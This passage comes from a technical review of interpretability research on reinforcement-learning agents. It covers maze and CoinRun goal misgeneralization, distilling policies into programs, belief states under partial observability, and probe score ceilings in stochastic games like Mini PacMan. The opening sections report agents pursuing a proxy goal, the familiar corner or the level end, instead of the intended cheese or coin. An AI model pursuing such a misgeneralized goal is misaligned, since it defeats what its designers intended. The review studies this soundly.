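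Mini and colleagues compared the behaviour of 13 of these networks, with sizes from 3 to 15. They left out sizes 1 and 2 because those agents never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares. For each network, they used three distances to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese in each of about 550 mazes. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when it was farther from the top-right corner, or when the walk to it from the decision square was longer, and both effects appeared in all 13 networks. The straight-line distance had a less consistent effect, with a negative coefficient in nine networks, zero in three and positive in one.

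The coefficients therefore give no sign that the corner's influence disappears at size 15, and they don't decline steadily. However, Mini and colleagues warn that the size of such coefficients is often an unreliable measure.

Changing the region size altered several conditions at once. Going from 5×5 to 15×15 increases the number of possible cheese squares from 25 to 225, allows the cheese to be further from the corner, makes the corner a worse guide to its location, and exposes the agent to more varied routes. Placing the cheese in one of 25 squares scattered across the maze would be one way to weaken the link with the corner without adding squares.

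The test positions were also more novel for some networks than for others. Mini and colleagues excluded mazes with cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares, so every test placed the cheese outside the size-5 network's training positions. The size-15 network's training would have included many of the test positions.

Because the mazes vary in size, a 5×5 region covers all of a small maze but only a corner of a large one. An agent trained with cheese placed in that region may have seen it in every part of the smaller mazes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a later version of the task with mazes of a fixed size, which would remove this problem. That version also generates the walls more simply, so its results would not be directly comparable with those of the original series.

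Nobody in this work measured how region size affects how easy the network's internals are to interpret. Mini and colleagues looked for goal channels only in the size-5 network. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines the same network and finds channels in the last convolutional layer that indicate which way to go. Following these channels leads to the cheese when it is in the familiar corner region, but they often point to the top right when it is elsewhere. The wrong goal is therefore fairly readable in one network, but it is unknown whether more varied training would make the right goal more readable.

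Langosco and colleagues examined internal computations only in CoinRun. They compared the agent's value estimate with and without a visible coin in 950 images from different stages of the levels. The coin made no discernible difference to the estimate, but the end of the level raised it. The agent's actions didn't quite match the estimate. When they made the end wall passable, the estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent went through it in all 114 cases.

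In the diversity experiment, Hilton and colleagues also trained their agent with the coin at the end of every level, and they found a feature for coins that raised the value estimate. The two groups used different versions of the game and different networks, so their results don't contradict each other. But a feature that recognises coins doesn't prove that the agent will seek them out. Hilton and colleagues note that coins and long walls always appear together at the end of a level, so a network could attribute value to them in many different proportions without changing its estimate. Moving the coin would separate it from the wall, and a study could then compare feature ratings with what the agent pursues.

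### Programs that copy a network's moves

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of environments, from balancing a pole to Atari games. They started with networks that other people had trained. They distilled each network, which means they trained a simpler policy to choose the same actions, and then measured the simpler policy instead of the original network.

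The simpler policies, or students, came in 15 variants. They included linear formulas, decision trees, trees whose branches test combinations of variables, and small neural networks. In basic imitation, the student learns from states that the expert network visited. In a method called DAgger, the student plays after the first round and the expert supplies the correct action for each state it reaches. A variant called Q-DAgger also gives each state a weight,

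w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the expert's value for the state and Q(s, a) its value for taking action a there. The student therefore pays more attention to states in which the worst action would be costly.

Kohler and colleagues wrote each student as a plain Python program that performs its operations one by one. They measured how long the program took to choose an action, as a proxy for how hard it would be for a person to work through one decision. They also measured the program's size in bytes, as a proxy for how hard it would be to read the whole policy. A large decision tree can take up many bytes but still run quickly, because it follows only one branch at each split. Trees were more interpretable than neural networks when measured by time, but a neural network could beat a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size.

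They did not test people, but they argue that these measures agree with earlier user studies. As a further check, they timed software that proves properties of the small neural networks, and the proofs took exponentially less time for networks that scored as more interpretable on their measures.

They then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to estimate the students' scores from seven attributes of the environment. For each measure, the attributes' importances add up to 100.

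| Attribute | Importance for time per action | Importance for program size |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the state | 80.87 | 35.52 |
| Length of the expert's episodes | 11.39 | 9.28 |
| Reward of a random agent | 2.26 | 4.75 |
| Reward of the expert | 1.51 | 16.80 |
| Reward needed to solve the task | 1.41 | 14.26 |
| Number or dimension of actions | 1.41 | 2.02 |
| Expert's reward minus the reward needed | 1.15 | 17.37 |

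State dimension is by far the most important attribute for predicting time. It is also the most important single attribute for program size, but the expert's reward, the reward needed and the gap between them have a combined importance of 48.43. These importances measure how much the forest relied on each attribute to make its predictions, not how the score would change if someone changed only that attribute.

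### What else changed with the size of the state

The environments came in three groups, which differed in much more than dimension.

| Group | Environments | Numbers in the state | Training method of the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic control tasks | 8 | 2 to 24 | PPO or DQN |
| Simulated robots | 4 | 8 to 17 | SAC |
| Atari games | 4 | 20, 180, 188 and 452 | DQN |

Every environment whose state has more than 24 numbers is an Atari game, and no environment has between 24 and 180. The forest can therefore use state dimension to separate the three largest Atari games from the other environments, so any other property those games share could explain part of the result. The experts' training methods differ between groups of environments, as do the imitation methods and the number of times Kohler and colleagues repeated them.

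The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the roughly 40,000 students come from only 16 environments.

The connection is partly arithmetic. A linear policy multiplies every number in the state by a separate weight for each action. That takes 6 multiplications for MountainCar, which has two numbers and three actions, and 3,240 for the Atari game Seaquest, which has 180 numbers and 18 actions. Written out one operation at a time, the Seaquest program has to be longer and slower, even if the extra numbers are useless. An ordinary decision tree tests only one number at each split, so it does not have to grow with the size of the state.

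Dimension also depends on how researchers describe the game. Kohler and colleagues gave the Atari students lists of objects instead of images. A full-colour Atari frame of 210 by 160 pixels contains 100,800 numbers, so switching to images would greatly increase the dimension without changing the game.

Difficulty is another possible explanation. Some students solved Pong, whose state has 20 numbers, and HalfCheetah, a simulated robot whose state has 17, but none solved Seaquest. Seaquest may be hard to play with a short program, or the imitation methods may not have found a good one. Researchers could isolate the effect of state size by adding irrelevant numbers to one game's state and, in a separate test, adding numbers that the agent needs.

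### A simple program and a legible network

Even a controlled experiment of this kind would not measure how legible the original network is, because distillation uses only the network's actions and, in Q-DAgger, its value estimates, not how the network computes them. If a ResNet and a DRC made the same move in every position, DAgger would get the same training examples from both. Their students would get the same scores apart from random variation, even if a probe could decode a plan from only one of the networks.

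A network can also be easier to understand than any small program that copies it. Taufeeque and colleagues could label most channels in the Sokoban DRC and describe how it extends a path. A decision tree testing one square at a time might need an enormous number of branches to reproduce its moves, because the tree can't apply one rule across the whole board.

A network can learn a simple policy in a complicated way. A one-line program can describe the behavior of an agent that always moves right, but the agent's network may still have thousands of activations that nobody can explain. The program would predict the agent's moves but would not show whether the network represents the coin, the end wall or neither.

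Distillation may also produce a policy that behaves differently from the expert. The students usually matched the experts on the classic control tasks, but on the robots and Atari games they performed worse on average, even with the best imitation methods. Kohler and colleagues judge the students as policies in their own right, so this difference is not a fault in their method. But anyone who used a student to explain its expert would also have to report how often the two chose the same action, including in unfamiliar states.

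## Partial observability and the need for memory

The Sokoban and maze agents could all see the whole puzzle. In many other environments, the current observation leaves out relevant information. This partial observability affects both what the agent has to compute and what a researcher should look for inside it.

### Hidden, remembered and uncertain

The term "partial observability" often covers three conditions at once: part of the state is currently hidden, the agent needs past observations to act well, and the agent is uncertain. These conditions don't always occur together, and any of them could affect interpretability.

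Suppose the agent cannot see one square of a Sokoban level that always has four boxes. If it sees three boxes, the fourth must be on the hidden square. The agent can work out the hidden part of the state with certainty from the current picture alone.

The T-Maze task adds a need for memory. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) uses a version in which the first observation shows whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end of a corridor. The agent has to remember this until it reaches the junction. If it remembers, and its moves always work as intended, it is never uncertain about its own position or the treasure's.

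An agent can also face uncertainty without needing memory. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes a grid world in which fog hides the cells the agent has not yet seen. The agent sees up to three cells away, unless a wall blocks its view, and every cell it has seen stays revealed. The latest picture therefore contains everything the agent has found out about the layout, but the agent doesn't know where the goal is until it comes into view.

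| Environment | Part of the state hidden | Past observations needed | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban with everything visible | No | No | No |
| Sokoban with one screened square and three visible boxes | Yes | No | No |
| T-Maze with reliable moves | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grid whose fog clears permanently | Yes | No | Yes |

Memory can also be useful in fully observable environments. The Sokoban DRC relies heavily on its hidden state to continue an unfinished plan. An agent's use of memory therefore doesn't show that its environment is partially observable.

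### One update for a hidden box

A belief state is a probability distribution over the possible states of the environment, given everything observed and done so far. If b(s) is the current probability of state s, and the agent takes action a and then observes o′, the new belief is

b′(s′) = O(o′ | s′) × Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Z

T is the probability that the action turns s into s′, and O is the probability of the observation if s′ is the true state. Dividing by Z, the sum of the numerators over all s′, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The sum over s predicts the effect of the action, and O corrects that prediction using what the agent sees.

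Suppose a screen covers two squares, B and D, and hides one box, which is at B with probability 0.6 or at D with probability 0.4. The agent stands next to B. On the far side of B is C, an empty square outside the screen, but the display fails to show a box at C half the time. The agent steps into B. If the box was there, the agent pushed it to C. Otherwise, it is still at D. The new picture shows C as empty.

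| | Box at C | Box at D |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction after the step | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability that C looks empty | 0.5 | 1 |
| Product | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| New belief, after dividing by 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

If the agent waits and C looks empty again, the probability that the box is there falls to 0.27. The two pictures are identical, but the correct belief has changed because the history is longer.

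The belief contains all the past information needed to choose the best action. An agent could therefore discard the history and keep only the belief, but a trained network does not necessarily do so.

### What a probe should look for

Researchers can check a probe for a box's position by looking at the board, if the board is visible. When it is hidden, the probe's target is a probability, which they have to calculate from the environment's rules and the full record of the episode. If there are too many possible states to do this exactly, they can use a particle filter, which tracks a large sample of guesses about the state and reweights them after each observation.

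Scoring the probe against the box's true position would be misleading. In the example, a network could hold exactly the right belief and a probe could read it perfectly, but its best guess about the position would be right only 57 percent of the time. On a visible board it would be right every time. The drop of 43 points comes from missing information, not from a less readable network. A fairer score compares the probe's probabilities q with the correct belief b, for instance through the divergence

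D = Σ_s b(s) log₂ [b(s) / q(s)]

which is zero when they agree and grows as they differ.

The usual Sokoban probes also read one square at a time, but a belief about the boxes can't always be split into separate probabilities for each square. Readings of 0.43 at C and 0.57 at D could describe one box that is in either place, or two possible boxes, each present or absent independently of the other. Telling these apart requires the joint probabilities. Four identical boxes can be arranged on 64 squares in 635,376 ways, so a complete belief about them could be too large to store or check, while a map with one probability per square needs only 64 numbers.

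Under partial observability, a sensible plan may be conditional, such as pushing a box right only if the next square turns out to be clear. A probe trained on where the box eventually went would count such a plan as wrong whenever something unexpected happened. The raw-board baseline also becomes too weak, because a recurrent network could beat it just by storing earlier observations. A fairer baseline would receive the same history, for example through an untrained copy of the network.

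### Five recurrent cells

Lambrechts and colleagues tested whether recurrent agents develop beliefs when nobody trains them to. The networks learned only to estimate the value of each action from the history. The researchers compared five recurrent cells (LSTM, GRU, BRC, nBRC and MGU), each with a different rule for updating the hidden state, and trained each cell four times per environment.

The environments were T-Mazes and two versions of Mountain Hike. In Mountain Hike, an agent climbs towards a summit, guided only by a noisy reading of its altitude. In the Varying version, it also starts out facing an unknown direction. To compare hidden states h with correct beliefs b, the researchers estimated their mutual information,

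I(h; b) = E[log₂ (p(h, b) / (p(h) p(b)))]

which is the number of bits that one reveals about the other on average. It rose during training, along with the agents' rewards. The table shows how closely the two were correlated across all five cells.

| Environment | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, corridor length 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, corridor length 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
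| T-Maze, length 50, with random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Varying Mountain Hike | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Both quantities increase with training, so training time alone may explain some of this correlation. The ranking of the cells also depended on the environment. The BRC was among the best in the shorter T-Mazes, with high rewards and mutual information, but among the worst in Varying Mountain Hike. A study that used only one of these environments would have reached a different conclusion about which cell tracks beliefs well.

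A score in bits doesn't show which part of the belief a network holds. The shorter T-Maze has 102 non-terminal states, or 51 positions for each of the two treasure locations, so a network that tracked everything would score about 6.7 bits. No network below 5 bits earned the maximum reward. But tracking position alone can score up to 5.7 bits, so a network could exceed 5 bits and still have to guess which way to turn. The estimate also comes from a neural network that can detect complicated relationships, so a high score doesn't mean a linear probe could read the belief.

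In a further test, Lambrechts and colleagues added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. During training, mutual information with beliefs about these variables fell, while mutual information with the relevant beliefs rose. Both kept changing long after the agent had learned the best policy in the T-Maze. An agent could therefore represent everything it needs and still score low on a probe for the complete belief.

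Agents that play equally well can also differ in how closely their hidden states match the correct beliefs. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) compared a recurrent agent that learned only from reward with one whose recurrent part learned to predict upcoming observations and rewards. One task was a two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines with unknown odds.

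One function was trained to map the agent's states to the correct beliefs, and another to map the beliefs back to the states. The second mapping is a stricter test than ordinary decoding. In a bandit with fixed odds, a win followed by a loss on one machine leads to the same belief as a loss followed by a win. If a network also stores the order, a probe could still decode the belief, but the belief alone would not be enough to reconstruct the network's state.

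The predictive agent matched the beliefs better in both directions, and Kuo and colleagues report that this held across a wide variety of tasks, even where both agents had optimal policies. However, the policy's training signal shaped the recurrent part of the reward-only agent but not that of the predictive agent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prediction.

### Maps in the memory of blind agents

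A belief about a building's layout is a kind of map. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents without cameras to reach a given point in simulated houses. Each agent received only the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading relative to the start. Its memory was an LSTM with no grid layout.

The agents reached the goal in 95.1 percent of attempts in houses they had never seen. When the researchers rebuilt the memory from only the latest observation, the success rate fell to nearly zero. It rose as they included more observations, up to about a thousand steps.

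Some of the memory's contents were easy to read. The agents had no collision sensor, but a linear classifier predicted from the memory, with 98 percent accuracy, whether the agent had hit something on its last move. Ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96 percent accuracy.

Reading the map required a decoder with several convolutional layers, much larger than the one-square probe used for Sokoban. Its predictions of where an agent could walk had an average overlap (shared area divided by combined area) of 32.5 percent with the true map, compared with 12.5 percent when it used the memory of an untrained network taken along the same path. The map was therefore partly recoverable from a memory with no spatial alignment.

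In another experiment, a second agent started the same journey with the first agent's final memory. Its path efficiency was 85.0 percent, compared with the first agent's 62.9, and it took shortcuts that the first agent had not. Scores were about 13 points lower with blank memories or memories from an untrained network. But the second agent had trained with memories from the first, so its success shows that those memories contain usable information but doesn't show that the first agent used all of it. The memory was also selective, since decoders located the agent's past positions less accurately when they were part of a detour.

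Wijmans and colleagues also tried to decode maps from an agent with a depth camera, the closest they came to varying visibility. The overlap was 40.1 percent with the trained memory and 42.9 percent with an untrained one. On a different measure, which gives equal weight to walkable and blocked areas, the trained memory scored higher, at 61.8 percent compared with 53.1 percent. The sighted agent's overlap was higher than the blind agent's, but training had added 20 points to the blind agent's overlap and nothing to the sighted agent's.

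The researchers suggest that an agent with a camera can find easier solutions than building a map. This is plausible, but the sighted agent also had a large image-processing network and different training data, and they tested it in different houses. Any of these differences could have changed the result.

The range of training environments also affects what is hidden from an agent. When Wijmans and colleagues trained a blind agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it learned the shortest paths and stopped following walls, but it failed completely in other houses. The agent's position and goal are enough to determine the best move in the one house it knows, but not in an unfamiliar house, where it doesn't know the location of the walls.

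Partial observability complicates the CoinRun experiment on level diversity. A network that has memorised 100 levels can predict how long each will take, even if the current image doesn't show it. With 100,000 levels that is much harder, so adding levels may increase hidden information as well as variety.

### Beliefs in networks that only predict

The clearest pictures of beliefs inside networks come from transformers that predict sequences. These transformers are not agents, since they choose no actions and their outputs don't affect what they observe next. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) generated the sequences with hidden Markov models, which move randomly between hidden states and emit a token with each move. An ideal observer would update its belief about the hidden state with the formula given earlier, but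 without the action.

One of their models has three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. The beliefs an ideal observer could reach form a fractal in this triangle. A linear map from the transformer's 64 activations to the triangle reproduced the fractal, even on data not used to fit the map. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to the centre.

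In a second model, 36 different beliefs occur, and the transformer represented them differently even though many of them lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between its representations matched distances between the beliefs well (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-token predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). No single layer contained the full pattern, so the researchers had to combine all the layers to find it.

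Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the network uses these beliefs, and their models had only three to five hidden states. They note that a hand-built transformer solves the second task without representing the beliefs linearly. The task therefore doesn't require linear readability, which results from how these networks were trained.

Later papers examine the mechanism and look for similar patterns elsewhere:

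- *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes an algorithm by which attention could carry out the updates.
- *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) develops the theory for beliefs that divide into separate parts.
- *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches large pretrained language models, and reports only one group of features for which both prediction and causal intervention support a belief interpretation.

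*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers to predict the joint behaviour of two simple simulated agents that respond to each other. The transformers stored a separate belief about each agent, and linear probes recovered both almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). Replacing one belief with a belief from another sequence moved the prediction about 98 percent of the way to what the new belief implied, and partial replacements gave intermediate predictions. This graded test suits beliefs better than an edit that either works or fails. However, such edits did not work well for some of the processes tested.

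Separate beliefs also need fewer dimensions than a joint belief. If the two simulated agents have r and s internal states and the second has x possible actions, a joint belief needs rsx − 1 dimensions and separate ones need r + sx − 2. When r, s and x are all three, the joint belief needs 26 dimensions and the separate ones need 10. Ehrlich and colleagues also found that recording the behaviour less finely can destroy this separation, so the way an experimenter describes an environment may affect how cleanly a network's beliefs separate.

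It's unclear how far these results apply to networks that learn from reward. A sequence predictor benefits from tracking anything that affects future tokens, but Lambrechts and colleagues' agents gradually dropped information irrelevant to reward. Finding a complete belief in a predictor is therefore weak evidence that an agent in the same environment would have one.

### A separate component for uncertainty

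Instead of searching for a belief after training, a designer can give it a place in the architecture. RWKV is a recurrent alternative to the transformer whose memory stays the same size however long the input is. Xiao (2026), in *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, proposes splitting the information that reaches the policy into two parts,

b_t = (μ_t, Σ_t)

where μ_t represents the agent's estimate and Σ_t its uncertainty. The policy uses both.

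Xiao tested the idea on a small task. Each episode has a hidden label of +1 or −1, and each observation is the label plus noise. The agent can wait, for a reward of −0.05, or guess, for a reward of 1 if correct and −1 if wrong. The noise level is also hidden and varies between episodes, so it helps to know how reliable the observations are. The experiment used a simplified version of the memory, not a full RWKV network.

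| Average reward | Usual noise levels | Higher noise than in training |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.909 | 0.630 |
| Recurrent summary of the evidence | 0.924 | 0.643 |
| Separate estimate and uncertainty | 0.919 | 0.650 |

With only three runs per design, the differences between the two recurrent agents are within the reported error. Memory made little difference to the reward, possibly because an agent without memory can wait for one unusually clear observation.

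Xiao presents the separate components as a way to make the agent's state easier to interpret, but the experiment doesn't show that they do. It measured reward and calibration (how well the agent's confidence matched its accuracy). It didn't test whether people could use Σ_t to predict when the agent would guess, whether editing Σ_t would make the agent wait longer, or whether a simple probe could recover the same uncertainty from the ordinary recurrent agent. If a probe could, the separate component would add little.

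In this simplified version, the two parts are a running mean and a running measure of uncertainty, so their meaning is fairly clear from the start. In the full design, the network learns how to fill them, and the basic training objective does not force Σ_t to equal the correct uncertainty. When Xiao added this requirement, average reward at the higher noise levels fell from 0.650 to 0.634.

*Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which a fixed particle filter calculates the belief and a network only encodes it for the policy. The paper lists interpretability as an advantage. Researchers can inspect the belief directly, but they still have to find out how the policy uses it.

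### Why a feedforward agent may have to sit out

If a hidden board requires memory, a feedforward agent that sees only the current picture may be unable to play it, which complicates any experiment that trains feedforward and recurrent agents on both visible and hidden boards. In the T-Maze, such an agent would choose the correct turn half the time at best, and the blind navigation agents reached almost no goals without memory. In the invented example from the start of the report, the feedforward agent's probe score of 0.40 on the occluded board might mean only that it had no workable plan for the probe to detect. More training would not raise its skill to the recurrent agent's level.

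A common workaround is frame stacking, which *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as joining the last n observations into one input. A feedforward agent can then play if everything it needs appeared within those n steps. In a T-Maze with a corridor of length 100, the stack would have to hold about 100 observations. Comparing this agent with a recurrent one would not test memory against no memory, because the stack is itself a form of memory, and the feedforward agent would also have a much larger input.

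Permanently clearing fog avoids this problem because the latest frame still shows what the agent has seen. This makes the comparison fair to a feedforward agent, but the experiment would then test hidden information and uncertainty without requiring memory.

### Changing visibility alone

No published study appears to have varied only visibility and measured how readable an agent's plan or belief became. The closest is *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025), which introduces ten small games, each in a fully visible and a partly hidden version. Both versions have the same underlying rules, actions and image size. Wang, He and colleagues trained agents with seven kinds of memory, using five seeds for each configuration.

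Wang and colleagues measure how much reward an agent with memory loses when information is hidden by subtracting its reward on the hidden version of a game from its reward on the visible version. They also compare agents with and without memory on the visible version, because adding memory can change performance even when nothing is hidden. This change differed across the seven kinds of memory, so rewards on the hidden games alone don't show which kinds remember best.

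To see what the agents used their memory for, the researchers used gradients to measure how strongly each past observation affected the current value estimate. Although the latest observation in a fully visible game contains everything relevant, the influence was spread over the whole episode for every kind of memory. Wang and colleagues regard this as a fault that lets irrelevant events distort later decisions. In Sokoban, the same pattern could be useful, because the DRC's current plan began with earlier observations. The measure shows how much past observations affect the value estimate, but not whether anyone can interpret what the network has stored.

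Other work has varied visibility but examined only performance. *Regret Minimization for Partially Observable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) masked the centre of the screen in one game and shortened the frame history in another.

*Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (2018) used a partly hidden version of Sokoban to test methods for evaluating policies. At each step, every square independently has a 90 percent chance of appearing empty, whatever it contains. An agent would need to watch a given wall for 22 steps to have a 90 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Switching from ordinary Sokoban to this version introduces hidden information, a need for memory and uncertainty together, so a change in interpretability could come from any of the three.

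## Randomness, moving opponents and episodes without a fixed end

A player can see the whole board and still not know what will happen next. Sokoban is deterministic, so an agent can work out its moves in advance and then make them. If moves sometimes fail or an opponent also moves, the agent needs a different kind of plan, and researchers need a different way to score their probes.

### Fixed and contingent plans

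A fixed plan is a list of moves, such as right, right, up. A contingent plan gives a move for each possible result, such as going right, then going up if that worked or trying right again if it didn't. In a predictable game, each move has only one possible result, so the two kinds of plan are equivalent.

If every move can turn out in two ways, a complete contingent plan for ten moves has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 decision points, compared with ten for a fixed plan. A map with one direction per square is far more compact, because each direction is the move to make if the agent reaches that square, by whatever route. The Sokoban DRC's plan has this layout, and the 2024 definition by Taufeeque and colleagues allows for it.

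The usual training labels would still hide most of the branches. Suppose that a slip sends a box onto a side square in 10 percent of episodes, and that the agent then pushes it up. The label for that square is "up" in those episodes and "never" in the rest. A probe that can output only one label is most accurate when it outputs "never", even if the network has stored the right response to the slip.

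An agent may also have no branches and make a new plan after every surprise. To test this, researchers can force a slip and check whether the agent's activations from before the slip predict its response better than the new position alone does.

### The ceiling on a probe's score

If each move goes as intended with probability 0.9, the agent completes a ten-move plan without a slip about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349). A researcher could therefore read the plan perfectly and still mispredict the full sequence of moves about 65 percent of the time.

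| Length of plan | No slips, if each move works 90% of the time | No slips, if each move works 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 moves | 59% | 95% |
| 10 moves | 35% | 90% |
| 16 moves | 19% | 85% |
| 30 moves | 4% | 74% |

How much a slip lowers the score also depends on what the probe predicts. If a slip leaves the agent where it was, the agent will usually try again and cross the same squares in the same directions, a little later. A probe for the direction at each square would stay just as accurate, while a probe for the tenth move would often be wrong. If slips push the agent sideways, both probes become less accurate.

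The remedy is to compare the probe with the best score that any predictor could get. Researchers save the complete state of the game, together with the network's memory, and replay the episode from that point many times with fresh random numbers. If p(y) is the share of replays in which the answer turns out to be y, then

ceiling = average over saved states of max p(y)

and the corrected score is

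(probe's score − baseline score) / (ceiling − baseline score)

If the baseline predicts the full ten-move sequence 5 percent of the time, the probe predicts it 32 percent of the time, and the ceiling is 35 percent, the corrected score is (0.32 − 0.05)/(0.35 − 0.05) = 0.27/0.30 = 0.90. In a fully predictable game with the same baseline, a probe would need a raw score of 90.5 percent to get the same corrected score.

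Too few replays make the ceiling look too high. If four moves are equally likely, the true ceiling is 25 percent, but in ten replays the most common move will turn up about 42 percent of the time on average. Researchers can avoid this by finding the most common answer in half of the replays and counting how often it occurs in the other half. Macro F1 needs a separate ceiling, because always giving the most likely answer, usually "never", does not maximise F1. If part of the board is hidden, each replay should start from a state drawn according to how probable each possible state is given what the agent has observed. Otherwise the ceiling assumes knowledge that the agent can't have.

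Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, note that a perfect model of the environment would give the exact distribution of an agent's future actions. They set this case aside as impractical in most settings, but researchers studying a small game already have such a model in the game's simulator.

In their own experiment, they trained several agents on Sokoban and counted a prediction as correct only if all of the next five actions matched. For MuZero, an agent that searches through a learned model of the game, accuracy rose from 40 to 87 percent when the predictor could see the agent's plan. The agents always took their preferred action, so almost nothing was left to chance. If each move had worked only 90 percent of the time, and every failed move had changed the next action, no predictor could have exceeded 59 percent. The errors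 that remained in the actual experiment also show that plans can change even in a predictable game, because MuZero searches again at every step and may then prefer another route.

Randomness can also remove the reason to plan. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) points out that planning is pointless if an agent's actions have no effect on what happens next. A score that is still low after the correction may therefore be accurate, because an agent in a very random game may have learned to look only a few moves ahead.

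### The DRC in Mini PacMan

In an appendix, Bush and colleagues report also training the best-known planning agent, a DRC(3,3), on Mini PacMan, a game with opponents. They trained it for 250 million steps, using the same method as for Sokoban. The agent walks through a maze and eats the food that initially lies on every open square, while ghosts chase it. Each maze also has four power pills. After the agent eats one, the ghosts flee for 20 turns and the agent can eat them. When all the food is gone, the same maze refills and new ghosts appear.

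The researchers first probed for the agent's approach direction, as in Sokoban, and found little evidence that the network represented it, probably because the concept covers the whole rest of the episode. In Sokoban the agent never returns to most squares, but in Mini PacMan it has to visit every open square to clear a level, and then the food comes back. It could be a hundred steps before the agent next visits a distant square.

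The agent also had little reason to plan that far. Training reduced the weight of a reward by 3 percent for each step of delay, so a reward counted for 61 percent of its value if it was 16 steps away and 5 percent if it was 100 steps away. The discount was the same in Sokoban, but a typical solution there takes only about 30 moves.

After some experimentation, Bush and colleagues found that probes could decode a version of the concept limited to the next 16 steps. They tried it with and without the direction:

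- **Whether the agent will visit the square.** A one-square probe was accurate, and a 3×3 probe did hardly any better.
- **Whether it will visit, and from which direction.** A 3×3 probe did much better than a one-square probe.

They suggest that each position in the memory may hold only whether the agent will visit that square, or that the network may also store the direction but spread it over neighbouring positions. In the first case, a 3×3 probe might still infer the direction from the order of squares along the path. The spatial alignment that was clear in Sokoban is therefore uncertain for directions in this game.

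The decoded plans mostly formed connected paths and developed step by step, as in Sokoban. But they did not extend to the end of the episode, and often led to a temporary target, such as a pill or a ghost the agent could currently eat. The agent also seemed to consider several plans at once and to change large parts of them as it went along. In the slides for a talk on the paper, Bush and colleagues call this "dynamic-horizon forward-facing" planning.

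They describe the F1 scores as relatively low and suggest that the 16-step concept only correlates with what the agent plans. If a pill is six steps away and the plan ends there, the probe has to predict ten more steps that the network hasn't planned yet. Probing for the path to the next pill or edible ghost would test this explanation. It would also help separate the effect of the horizon from that of surprises, since cutting the concept to 16 steps reduces both.

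Bush and colleagues call the results very preliminary. They examined one agent, illustrated its plans with a few example episodes and did not report editing its activations, so nobody knows whether changing one of these plans would redirect the agent. They trained the probes on 23,000 steps, which would be only 46 mazes if each episode lasted 500 steps.

### What else changed, and how random the game is

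Mini PacMan differs from Sokoban in much more than predictability.

| | Sokoban | Mini PacMan |
|---|---|---|
| Board | 8×8 | 13×13 |
| Possible contents of a square | 7 | 14 |
| Other moving characters | None | Ghosts that chase or flee |
| Goals | Four fixed targets | Food, pills and, at times, ghosts |
| Rewards | 1 for a box on a target, −1 for taking it off, 10 for finishing, −0.01 per step | 1 for food, 2 for a pill, 5 for a ghost |
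| End of episode | All boxes on targets, or 115 to 120 steps | Agent eaten, or a level not cleared within 500 steps |

Even the larger board could make plans harder to read. The recurrent layers of the DRC(3,3) can carry information across an 8×8 board in one move, but not across a 13×13 one, and the pool-and-inject shortcut passes on only a summary of each channel.

Ghosts also make the rules less local. In Sokoban, what happens on a square depends on the squares around it. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a post summarising the Sokoban work, argues that this suits the DRC's grid-shaped memory especially well. A ghost that takes the shortest path to the agent, however, may turn left or right because of a wall on the other side of the maze.

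The game may not be random within a level. Bush and colleagues state that the ghosts chase the agent using A* search, which finds a shortest path and, with a fixed rule for ties, gives the same answer every time. The maze and the number of ghosts are random, but if nothing in the chase is, an agent that always takes its preferred action would make the same moves in every replay of a level. The ceiling would then be 100 percent, and randomness could not explain the low scores.

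However, Bush and colleagues describe their game as similar to one in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020), where the ghosts usually head for the agent but sometimes move at random. Hamrick and colleagues call this a small amount of stochasticity. If the later version kept this rule, the ceiling could be much lower. Suppose that each of two ghosts moved at random on 5 percent of its steps. There would be only a 19 percent chance that neither did so in 16 steps, although many of the random moves would not affect the agent's route. Replaying a few hundred positions would show how random the game is.

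A ghost can also surprise the agent without any randomness. To predict the ghost's moves 16 steps ahead, the network would have to work out its shortest path at each step, which depends on where the agent goes. The agent may revise its plan because it could not do that calculation. The replay ceiling measures what someone with the simulator could predict, so it doesn't correct for this limit on the network. Low scores under a high ceiling could therefore mean that the agent's plans are short-lived or that the probe reads them badly.

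### Opponents and partners in other games

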